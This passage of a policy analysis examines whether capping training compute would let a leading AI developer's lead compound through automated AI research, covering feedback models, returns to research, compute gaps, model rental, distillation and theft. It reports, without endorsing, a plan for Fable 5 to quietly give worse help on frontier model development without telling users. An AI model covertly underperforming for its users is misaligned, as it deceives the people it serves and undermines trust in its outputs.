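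The first term is the loop through algorithms alone. In the others, ε_{Y,C} is the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by one per cent. Similarly, ε_{C,T} and ε_{C,D} measure how capability responds to training compute and to data, and ε_{Ȧ,E} and ε_{Ȧ,K} measure how yearly progress responds to experiment compute and to inference compute.

Cunningham and colleagues do not apply this condition to a cap, so the following is an inference from their formula. Once a developer trains at the cap, it cannot turn revenue into a larger run, so ε_{C,T} drops out and the other terms stay. Revenue can still buy training data, chips for experiments and chips to run AI researchers. A cap on each run therefore makes self-sustaining acceleration harder to reach but does not rule it out, even if the first term is below 1. Nobody has good estimates of the remaining elasticities, so how much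 of the total the cap removes is unknown.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model similar feedback loops across a whole economy. They calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector, and that automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production. Under a cap on training runs, better chips could still make experiments and inference cheaper. But the threshold would be higher than 13 per cent, because the calculation lets extra compute train better models too. It also assumes that tasks only people can do never hold up the rest, although Davidson and colleagues expect that they would.

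A cap might also weaken the loop through algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this in an appendix with an extreme case in which new methods work only in runs large enough to use them:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

If training compute T stays at 100 units, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. The leader's AI researchers could then keep finding better methods that nobody under the cap could use. The gains from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling grew with the size of training runs, which is some evidence that the value of better methods depends on compute in this way.

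Cunningham and colleagues interpret the same evidence differently. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because runs were growing and such methods were useful. Under a lasting cap, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The feedback loop could then recover after a slow start.

Another feedback loop needs no extra training compute. If AI researchers find ways to run models with less compute, the same chips can run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat the efficiency of running models as a separate stock that grows alongside training efficiency, and show that growth in both can sustain acceleration when training efficiency alone cannot. They judge this loop weak at present, because METR's agents gained very little in the NanoGPT speedrun after spending the first few thousand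 dollars.

### Growth spurts

AI systems will probably help more with some parts of training than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls. Split training into two processes whose compute costs add up, and let AI improve only one of them. Overall efficiency A then depends on the efficiency of each process:

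$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If each process uses half the compute at the start, making the second one ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55 per cent of the original, and making it 100 times as efficient cuts it to 50.5 per cent. However good the AI becomes at the second process, it can at most double overall efficiency. The feedback weakens as the process improves, because the effect of each further one per cent gain is proportional to the share of compute the process still uses. That share falls from 50 per cent to 9 and then to 1.

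A spurt can also end because a process is near its limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results with little compute, such as making models faster to run, and least with new network designs, which take large runs to test. Yet the MIT study of algorithmic progress found that a few design changes produced most of the gains.

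AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. The leader would then have far better automated researchers than its followers, but its lead in other uses of AI would grow less.

A spurt affects the gap in the same way as the one-time jumps that AI agents can give a leader, and copying gradually undoes it. In the earlier example, the efficiency gap has settled at about 3 and δ = 1. If a spurt quickly doubles the leader's efficiency, the gap jumps to about 6. It then shrinks to about 4 after one year and 3.5 after two, if the follower never has a spurt of its own. If copying is slow, at δ = 0.2, two thirds of the extra distance remains after two years. A follower whose own AI becomes good enough to have the same spurt would catch up sooner, because the leader and follower would run into the same ceiling. The leader gains more if it uses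 the spurt to get AI working on the process that was limiting its progress, because one spurt can then lead to another.

### The case for acceleration at fixed computing power

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson make the most detailed argument that progress could accelerate without more chips. They suppose that AI systems become able to do every task in AI research and that total computing power then stays fixed.

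Their toy model has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling is harder. If the second takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months, though some physical limit would end the process first.

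Whether the feedback would sustain itself depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate r from the period when people did the research. An analysis by Epoch AI puts it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need and 3.5 for a type of logic puzzle. Such figures leave out post-training and new abilities, so Eth and Davidson adjust upwards to a range of 1 to 4.

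They accept that this range comes from years in which computing power grew quickly. Researchers may have made easy discoveries each time larger runs became possible, and these would stop if hardware stayed fixed. They therefore lower the range to 0.5 to 2, and put the probability of self-sustaining acceleration with fixed hardware at 30 to 60 per cent.

One objection is that a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers with plenty of time could find bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as its result is clear and learn more from each one. They could also turn to work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and the software that surrounds a model. Some of these workarounds are speculative, and they work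 only if labour can replace compute in research, which Whitfill and Wu's data don't settle. Eth and Davidson concede that relying on them could slow progress and lower r substantially.

Another objection is that training a new model takes months, no matter how many researchers are waiting for it. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten its training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they would fit into eight months.

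Training time matters even less under a low cap. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a data centre with 100,000 H100s less than three hours, so the leader could train a new model every day. Gathering data and testing the model would take longer than the run.

A cap is harsher in other respects than Eth and Davidson's scenario. They expect the first fully automated researchers to have been trained with far more compute than a human brain uses to learn from birth to age 30, which they put at about 10²⁴ FLOP. They take this as a sign that algorithms could still improve a great deal. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would remove that margin, although a brain need not be the most efficient learner possible. Their scenario also begins when fully automated researchers already exist. Under a cap, the leader would need to already have such a system when the cap takes effect or build one within it.

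Software could improve quickly even if the feedback fizzles out. Eth and Davidson calculate that if software doubles in the first month and r is 0.7, it improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. In that case, if software counts as algorithmic efficiency, δ = 1 and a follower's own research adds half an order of magnitude a year, the efficiency gap between leader and follower grows from about 3-fold to about 9-fold within six months, then falls to about 6-fold by the end of the year.

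### Newer estimates of the return

Eth and Davidson treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of earlier ones. Tadepalli (2026), of the research institute GovAI, objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, at AI research. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work a chip can do on those tasks. Both have to grow fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

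If AI can do only half the tasks, the half that people still do limits research. With the substitution figure Tadepalli uses, research could then reach at most about six times its human-only level, however many copies of the AI were running. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. But the same number of chips must then cover more tasks, so research approaches the ceiling only if each chip does more work.

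Tadepalli estimates two returns, both with the same threshold of 1. The return for the range of tasks, which he derives from the growth of METR's time horizon, is 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22). The return for work per chip is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he repeatedly draws all the uncertain inputs at random, acceleration sustains itself in 49 per cent of cases. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. Acceleration never happens in the slowest fifth of cases for that input, and happens in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

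Tadepalli's 49 per cent figure accounts only for the compute that runs AI researchers. Including limits on training and experiments would probably lower it, so it is not a forecast for a developer under a cap.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on newer estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They consider the evidence on compute limits mixed and believe that today's productivity gains are still below the threshold but approaching it. The paper is not an independent check on the Forethought argument, because its 22 authors include Eth and Davidson as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

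### What each view implies for k

These estimates can be converted into the feedback strength k. If the two feedbacks in the basic condition sum to 𝓔, then near any given point

$$k = g_A\,(\mathcal{E} - 1)$$

where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency in logarithmic terms, about 1.1 a year for threefold growth and 2.3 for tenfold. When AI does all the research and its output rises in step with software, 𝓔 − 1 equals 1 − 1/r. The table assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Duplication would move every value of k closer to zero without changing its sign.

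| Estimate | Pace of efficiency gains | k |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 9% per ECI point | 3× a year | −0.5 |
| The same, with Ho's newer growth rate | 10× a year | 0.2 |
| Tadepalli, central estimate | 10× a year | 0.15 |
| Eth and Davidson, r = 0.5 | 2× a month | −8 |
| Eth and Davidson, r = 2 | 2× a month | 4 |

The first three rows describe research at roughly today's pace. Their k is negative or small, so a gap would not compound unless followers copied very slowly. The last two rows describe a laboratory that AI has fully automated, in which progress is already many times faster. At that speed, the same uncertainty about r produces a much larger uncertainty about k. A value of r just above 1.1 would raise k above δ = 1, while a value just below 1 would make the leader slow down. The figures from Tadepalli and from Eth and Davidson concern how much work AI researchers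 can do on a given set of chips. They apply to training efficiency only if both improve at about the same rate, as Eth and Davidson expect.

We therefore cannot tell from public data even whether k is positive, but we can put a rough upper limit on its recent average. About 19 months after releasing its first coding agent, Anthropic reported that AI had brought no sustained doubling of its pace. Suppose efficiency would have risen by v powers of ten a year without help from AI. Then that help added less than v to the yearly speed, while efficiency rose by at least 1.6v in total over those 19 months. Each tenfold gain thus added less than about 0.6 to the speed. This limit is below the copying rate of 1 in the main examples and well above the slow rate of 0.2. It depends on one company's account of itself and could miss a sharp rise in the last few months.

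Laboratories could measure k much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and inference. They also want a randomised trial of how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would alone remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself. But k changes as AI takes over more of the research and as particular parts of training reach their limits. A value measured during a growth spurt would be too high for later years, and today's value may be too low for a laboratory whose AI needs no human help.

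## Who would have the best models and the computing power to run them as researchers?

However strong the feedback is, automated researchers need chips to run on, and a cap on each training run does not redistribute chips, though it does make training more equal. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a thousand H100s can train a model of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a follower with a modest data centre could use the whole allowance as easily as a leader with a hundred times as many chips. A tenfold advantage in computing power, which today allows both bigger models and more research, would allow only more research under the cap.

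### How unequal developers are

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. AI laboratories spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. This is also true of poorer companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu, which spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

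Anthropic published accounts in October 2026, before selling shares, that show how a leading AI developer divides its compute. The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The last two rows are Tom's Hardware's own estimates.

| Spending on compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
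| Total | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Two thirds of the total now goes to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Spending on these grew fivefold in a year, while spending to serve paying customers grew a little over twofold.

Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, and thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy and China's own chip production is behind. Zhipu's head, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The follower's lag in calendar time levels off if the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's stays the same, but grows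 if American companies pull further ahead in chips.

### When chips become staff

The gap could also widen even if the compute ratio stays the same. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that leading companies can run more of the best AIs on their research than their competitors. It thought the resulting gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive at the time, and expected this to change within a few years.

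A simple example shows why. Suppose research labour L and experiment compute K matter equally, and the pace of research doubles when both rise fourfold:

$$\text{pace} \propto (L \times K)^{1/4}$$

The leader has ten times the follower's compute but only twice as many researchers, because hiring people is easier than buying chips. Its research therefore runs about 2.1 times as fast as the follower's. If equally good AI systems do the research at both developers, labour depends on chips, so the leader has ten times as much of it and its research runs 3.2 times as fast. With δ = 1, the calendar lag settles at about eight months instead of six. The lag grows even though neither developer has bought more chips, because the follower has lost the advantage of having more researchers relative to its compute.

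This change happens once and does not make the gap compound. It also happens gradually, as AI takes over more of the work.

The gains may already be larger than they were in April. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and reported in November that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, gave an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI. If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling, AI alone makes progress at least 1.5 times as fast.

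The rough upper limit of 0.6 on k now looks less secure, because it relied on Anthropic's statement in September that it had seen no sustained doubling due to AI. But METR measured the progress of models, which also depends on larger training runs, and Anthropic's spending on research compute rose very quickly over the same period. If pace grows with the square root of research compute, a fivefold increase would make research 2.2 times as fast without any better researchers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the faster progress came from AI and how much from compute, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

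### How many agents the laboratories run

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's report on the company's September post. If they all worked around the clock, they would work as many hours each day as 90,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Many agents probably spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, so they do less work than that. Some of their work also isn't aimed at improving algorithms. In a sample week in July, about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-led research went to safety work.

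OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

That growth was sudden. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reads the company's chart as showing almost nothing per researcher in February, about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. His best guess is that it jumped because staff gained access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model increased how much research OpenAI handed to agents within weeks, while people outside the company could not use it until September.

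Most of the agents' output at OpenAI goes into research and infrastructure code, technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning is still a very small share. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so agents alone don't explain the record.

### Why ten times the agents is not ten times the speed

A laboratory with ten times as many agents makes progress less than ten times as fast, because the agents duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for the same chips and for people to choose between the results. If, as Gan assumes, the pace of progress grows with the square root of research compute, ten times the compute gives about 3.2 times the pace.

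Nobody has measured the exponent well. The table shows how much it matters when a leader and a follower have equally good models and δ = 1.

| Exponent | Pace with 10× the research compute | Pace with 100× the research compute | Calendar lag with a 10× compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0× | 4.0× | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 10× | 8 months |
| 0.7 | 5.0× | 25× | 10 months |

Research compute here includes experiments as well as agents. A leader that used its extra chips only to run more agents would gain less than if it also ran more experiments. In the example with L and K, increasing labour tenfold without adding experiments makes research only about 1.8 times as fast.

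Even when AI only makes people work faster, estimates differ on how much overall progress speeds up. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise its staff's productivity about ten times more than it had observed before overall progress doubled. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, takes this to mean a speed-up of about 40-fold and finds it far too pessimistic. It guesses that staff working five times as fast would be enough. With the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported, progress would speed up about 1.8-fold by Redwood's guess and 1.3-fold by Anthropic's estimate. METR's finding fits Redwood's guess better, although its interval is wide enough to include both.

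### More copies or faster ones?

A 2025 forum post, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compares three imaginary companies that do research with different amounts of time and numbers of people. Each has the same total compute, equal to one H100 chip running for ten million years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
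| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading laboratory | Much as at leading laboratories today | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its researchers think 50 times as fast, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year. SlowCorp has much less time and staff than NormalCorp, and the post's writer expects it to make at most a tenth as much progress. The writer argues that anyone who agrees that these limits would greatly slow a company should expect a similarly large speedup from more time and staff. The writer guesses that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

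The writer allows for crowding, where each added researcher contributes less, by using an exponent of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Both increases therefore count as roughly three times the labour. At an exponent of 0.3, having ten times as many copies of an AI researcher only doubles the labour, whereas having copies that think ten times as fast multiplies it by ten.

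In the scenario, one AI researcher running at 50 times human speed needs about ten H100s, and NormalCorp's successor uses a fifth of its ten million chips to run 200,000 of them. A follower with one million chips could run 20,000 copies of the same model at the same speed. It would have about half the leader's effective labour but only a tenth of its experiment compute. Having fewer chips would therefore hurt the follower mainly by limiting what it can test. It would lose much more if its model were slower or made worse decisions.

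One objection to the argument is that a company normally hires staff until another dollar spent on salaries is as useful as another dollar spent on compute, so losing most of the staff would hurt much more than adding staff would help. The writer doubts this because research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 and extra compute has kept helping.

A commenter replies that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which has not grown in the same way. This is the idea behind Whitfill and Wu's second model. The post's writer answers that a company could aim for a smaller final model, of perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, and run many experiments near that size. It would give up about three orders of magnitude of training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. A cap would impose this choice on both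 leader and follower. The commenter agrees that the plan is plausible but doubts that small models can reveal everything, since experiments on models the size of GPT-2 might never have led to reasoning models or to models that use software tools. This doubt is weaker under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which allows about 500 times GPT-2's training compute, than under a much lower cap.

### Models that are older than the cap

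The MIRI draft lets owners keep running existing models that exceed the cap, and new models under the cap might need anywhere from two years to more than ten to match today's best. Until then, a developer with one of these older models would have the best AI researchers, while a follower without one would have to use models trained under the cap. This would speed up the leader's research and widen the gap.

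The feedback is also weaker while the old model remains the leader's best researcher, because better training algorithms do not then give the leader a better one. They help only by reducing the compute that experiments need and by improving the small amounts of further training that the draft allows on existing models. In the mathematical model, the leader starts with a high speed v and a k close to zero, so the gap widens and then settles. The feedback could return once permitted models became better researchers than the old one, if no follower had caught up by then.

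More than one company would have the advantage. Many followers would have strong models of their own from before the cap, such as DeepSeek-V3. The cap would preserve the ranking at the moment it took effect, so developers would have a reason to finish their largest training runs just before then.

### Renting the leader's model

A follower can also rent the leader's model and use it as a researcher. If it can do so as soon as the leader can, the feedback no longer favours the leader, because each gain in the leader's efficiency speeds up both developers. With E_L as the leader's gain so far, the follower's speed and the gap become

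$$\frac{dE_F}{dt} = a + kE_L + \delta G, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = v - a - \delta G$$

The feedback strength k no longer appears in the second equation, so the gap settles at (v − a)/δ however strong the feedback is. The gap can compound only if the leader keeps its best model to itself or gets more out of it than the follower does.

The leader can usually get more research out of its model than a follower that rents it. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar they paid it in the first half of 2026. So on average, a follower that rents Claude pays nearly seven times what Anthropic spends to run the same agents. If a follower's 300 researchers each used agents at OpenAI's median rate of $600 a day, it would pay $45 million over a year of 250 working days. At $7,000 a day, which OpenAI's heaviest users exceed, it would pay over $500 million.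 A small developer could perhaps pay the lower sum but probably not the higher one.

The leader can also refuse to rent out its best model, or limit what customers may do with it. In June 2026, Anthropic published a description of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, in which it announced safeguards that would make Fable 5 less effective at helping customers develop leading language models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Willison says the company retreated after an outcry from researchers. METR later still mentioned limits on Fable 5, so the retreat may have been partial. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, complained that Anthropic was using its top model for its own research while hindering others, and proposed the opposite rule.

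Laboratories also use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration at Anthropic is hard to see in public models alone, and including internal ones raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. The think tank IFP warned in a 2026 report that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses itself and those it offers the public. Outsiders cannot copy internal models by distillation because they never see the outputs.

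How much the leader gains from having better models first depends on how long followers must wait for them. Suppose a year of progress in models doubles the speed of research. If a follower gets each model six weeks late, its AI researchers are about 8 per cent slower than the leader's, which adds about a month to the lag when δ = 1. If the leader withholds its models for a year, the follower's own research runs at half the leader's speed and the lag settles at six months, even if the two have equal computing power.

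### Where would the spare chips go?

If a cap freed chips from giant training runs, developers could use them to serve customers or do more research. The best evidence that the chips would not sit idle comes from OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August the company restricted work on its new Astra model to more secure systems, after early signs that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. In the following week, OpenAI used 59.2 per cent fewer chips on Astra-class models in the training and experiments it analysed, but 17.2 per cent more on other models. The increase made up about 85 per cent of the loss, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction lasted only a week in these data, and the company moved chips from one kind of research to another, so the episode gives little evidence about serving customers. But it suggests that researchers quickly find other uses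 for chips that a rule takes away from one kind of model.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that much of the spare compute would go to research. The company says its customers want more compute than it has, and in the first half of 2026 each dollar it spent on serving them brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. It still put at least 66 per cent of its compute into training, research and internal use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" so that AI improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A cap would strengthen this motive, because better algorithms would be the main remaining way to build a better model.

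Companies also have a strong motive to serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annual revenue at the mid-2026 rate. A company that could no longer impress investors with ever larger models might prefer to sell more use of the models it has. IFP wants governments to encourage this shift, which suggests that it does not expect companies to make it on their own.

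A cap would free a fairly small amount of computing power. If final training runs take only a tenth of development compute, as one estimate found for OpenAI in 2024, moving all of it to other research would add about 11 per cent. If the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, it would rise by about 5 per cent. New chips would add far more. Anthropic has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it owes Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 whether or not it uses the chips. A cap on the size of training runs would leave those contracts in force, and the company would have to find other uses for the chips.

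## How fast can followers copy what leaders find?

A follower with far fewer chips can still keep up if it quickly learns what the leader discovers. Followers learn through published papers, researchers who change employers, attempts to rebuild a rival's method, training on a rival's outputs, and theft. In the mathematical model, the copying rate δ covers all such learning.

### Papers and people

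Followers can copy a method most easily when it is published. Muon set its first record in the NanoGPT speedrun in October 2024, and about nine months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, which was trained with it. The code was public, so Moonshot didn't have to guess how Muon worked, but it had to make sure that a method developed on a tiny model still worked on one thousands of times as large.

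Leaders also learn from what followers publish. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with inventing MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Gan's law includes only what the follower learns from the leader. If leaders kept their methods secret while followers went on publishing, the leaders would still learn from followers, and the leaders' speed v would rise.

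Researchers who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral AI in the spring of 2023 and released their first model, Mistral 7B, that September. It scores 111 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to the data behind *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Falcon-40B, an open model released four months earlier with more than five times as many parameters, scores 104. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Mistral's success came from what its founders already knew.

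People also move in the other direction, and the leaders pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some knowledge spreads without anyone changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988) explained in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers who need specialised know-how often cannot find it in publications, and that engineers at competing firms are most likely to have it.

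### Rebuilding a method that is known to work

Once a rival succeeds, a follower knows that a method exists, which makes it worth spending money to find it. The best-documented case is Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2. A small academic team knew the outline of its design, but not the exact architecture, loss functions or training methods. Within seven months the team had built its own system, RoseTTAFold. It published the results in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published its full description.

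RoseTTAFold was a good copy of AlphaFold 2 but less accurate, scoring 80 per cent on one measure against AlphaFold 2's 90. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half the training compute, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹, but guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still more efficient.

Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its R1 model four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively guesses that o1's used ten times as much. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after the announcement. If the rumour is right, Anthropic copied the idea in a small part of that time and presumably spent the rest on training, testing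 and preparing the release.

All these delays start from the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier, so its rivals were further behind its research than the dates suggest.

Rebuilding a method also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a new method instantly would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. A cap would remove most of that delay, because a modest data centre could finish even the largest permitted run in days. The follower would still have to run experiments to find out which details matter.

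### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller versions of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training set held 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words). DeepSeek released the distilled models on the same day as R1, so distillation added no visible delay. The table gives their scores on competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

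| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 70% | 94% | 59% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 29% | 84% | 34% |

Distillation saves more compute on some tests than on others. Epoch AI finds that distilled models reached a given GPQA score with several times less pre-training compute, and a given MATH score with at least hundreds of times less. Large savings on one test are weak evidence of general ability, so Epoch AI also looked for models that did well on many tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models probably have several times fewer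 parameters than the models that taught them. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time, though the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy and weakly guesses that distillation can cut compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distillation also cannot replace the large-scale reinforcement learning in which a reasoning model learns from its own trial and error, so the follower still has to build its own system for that training.

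Some followers seem to use distillation on a large scale. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax would have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

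Distillation helps a follower reach a capability that already exists, but it does not reveal the leader's algorithms. A developer that relies on distillation cannot go further until a better teacher model is available. A leader can also slow distillation by restricting access to its best models.

### Theft

In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets for use in China. They alleged that he began copying confidential files in May 2022, almost two years before the charges, and copied more than 500 over about a year. The secrets mainly concerned Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. Under a cap, such secrets would save the thief chip time but would not reduce the FLOP needed to train a model.

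Stolen training code could raise a follower's algorithmic efficiency, and stolen weights would give it the leader's finished model without the method behind it. Gan's law describes smooth copying, so it doesn't capture either kind of theft. In the example with v = 1, a = 0.5 and δ = 1, the efficiency gap settles at about 3. If a theft closed the gap at once and nothing else changed, it would be back at about 2 after one year and 2.7 after two, so a follower would have to steal repeatedly to stay level.

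### How far behind are followers now?

The best measurements of this lag compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies with much less compute than the American leaders, so the lag between open and closed models is a reasonable stand-in for the lag between followers and leaders.

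Edwards and Emberson, who work at Epoch AI, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They counted a closed model as significantly better if the open one beat it in fewer than 5 per cent of random redraws of the benchmark data. This test favours the open model in close cases, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

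Epoch AI's earlier figure for the lag, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The increase to four months is weak evidence of a widening lead because it rests on only five months of newer data.

Another definition gives a similar number. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the time since any closed model first reached the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks. By this measure, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind.

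Britain's AI Security Institute measures a narrower skill, cybersecurity, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It finds that leading open models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The seven-month figure comes mainly from a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

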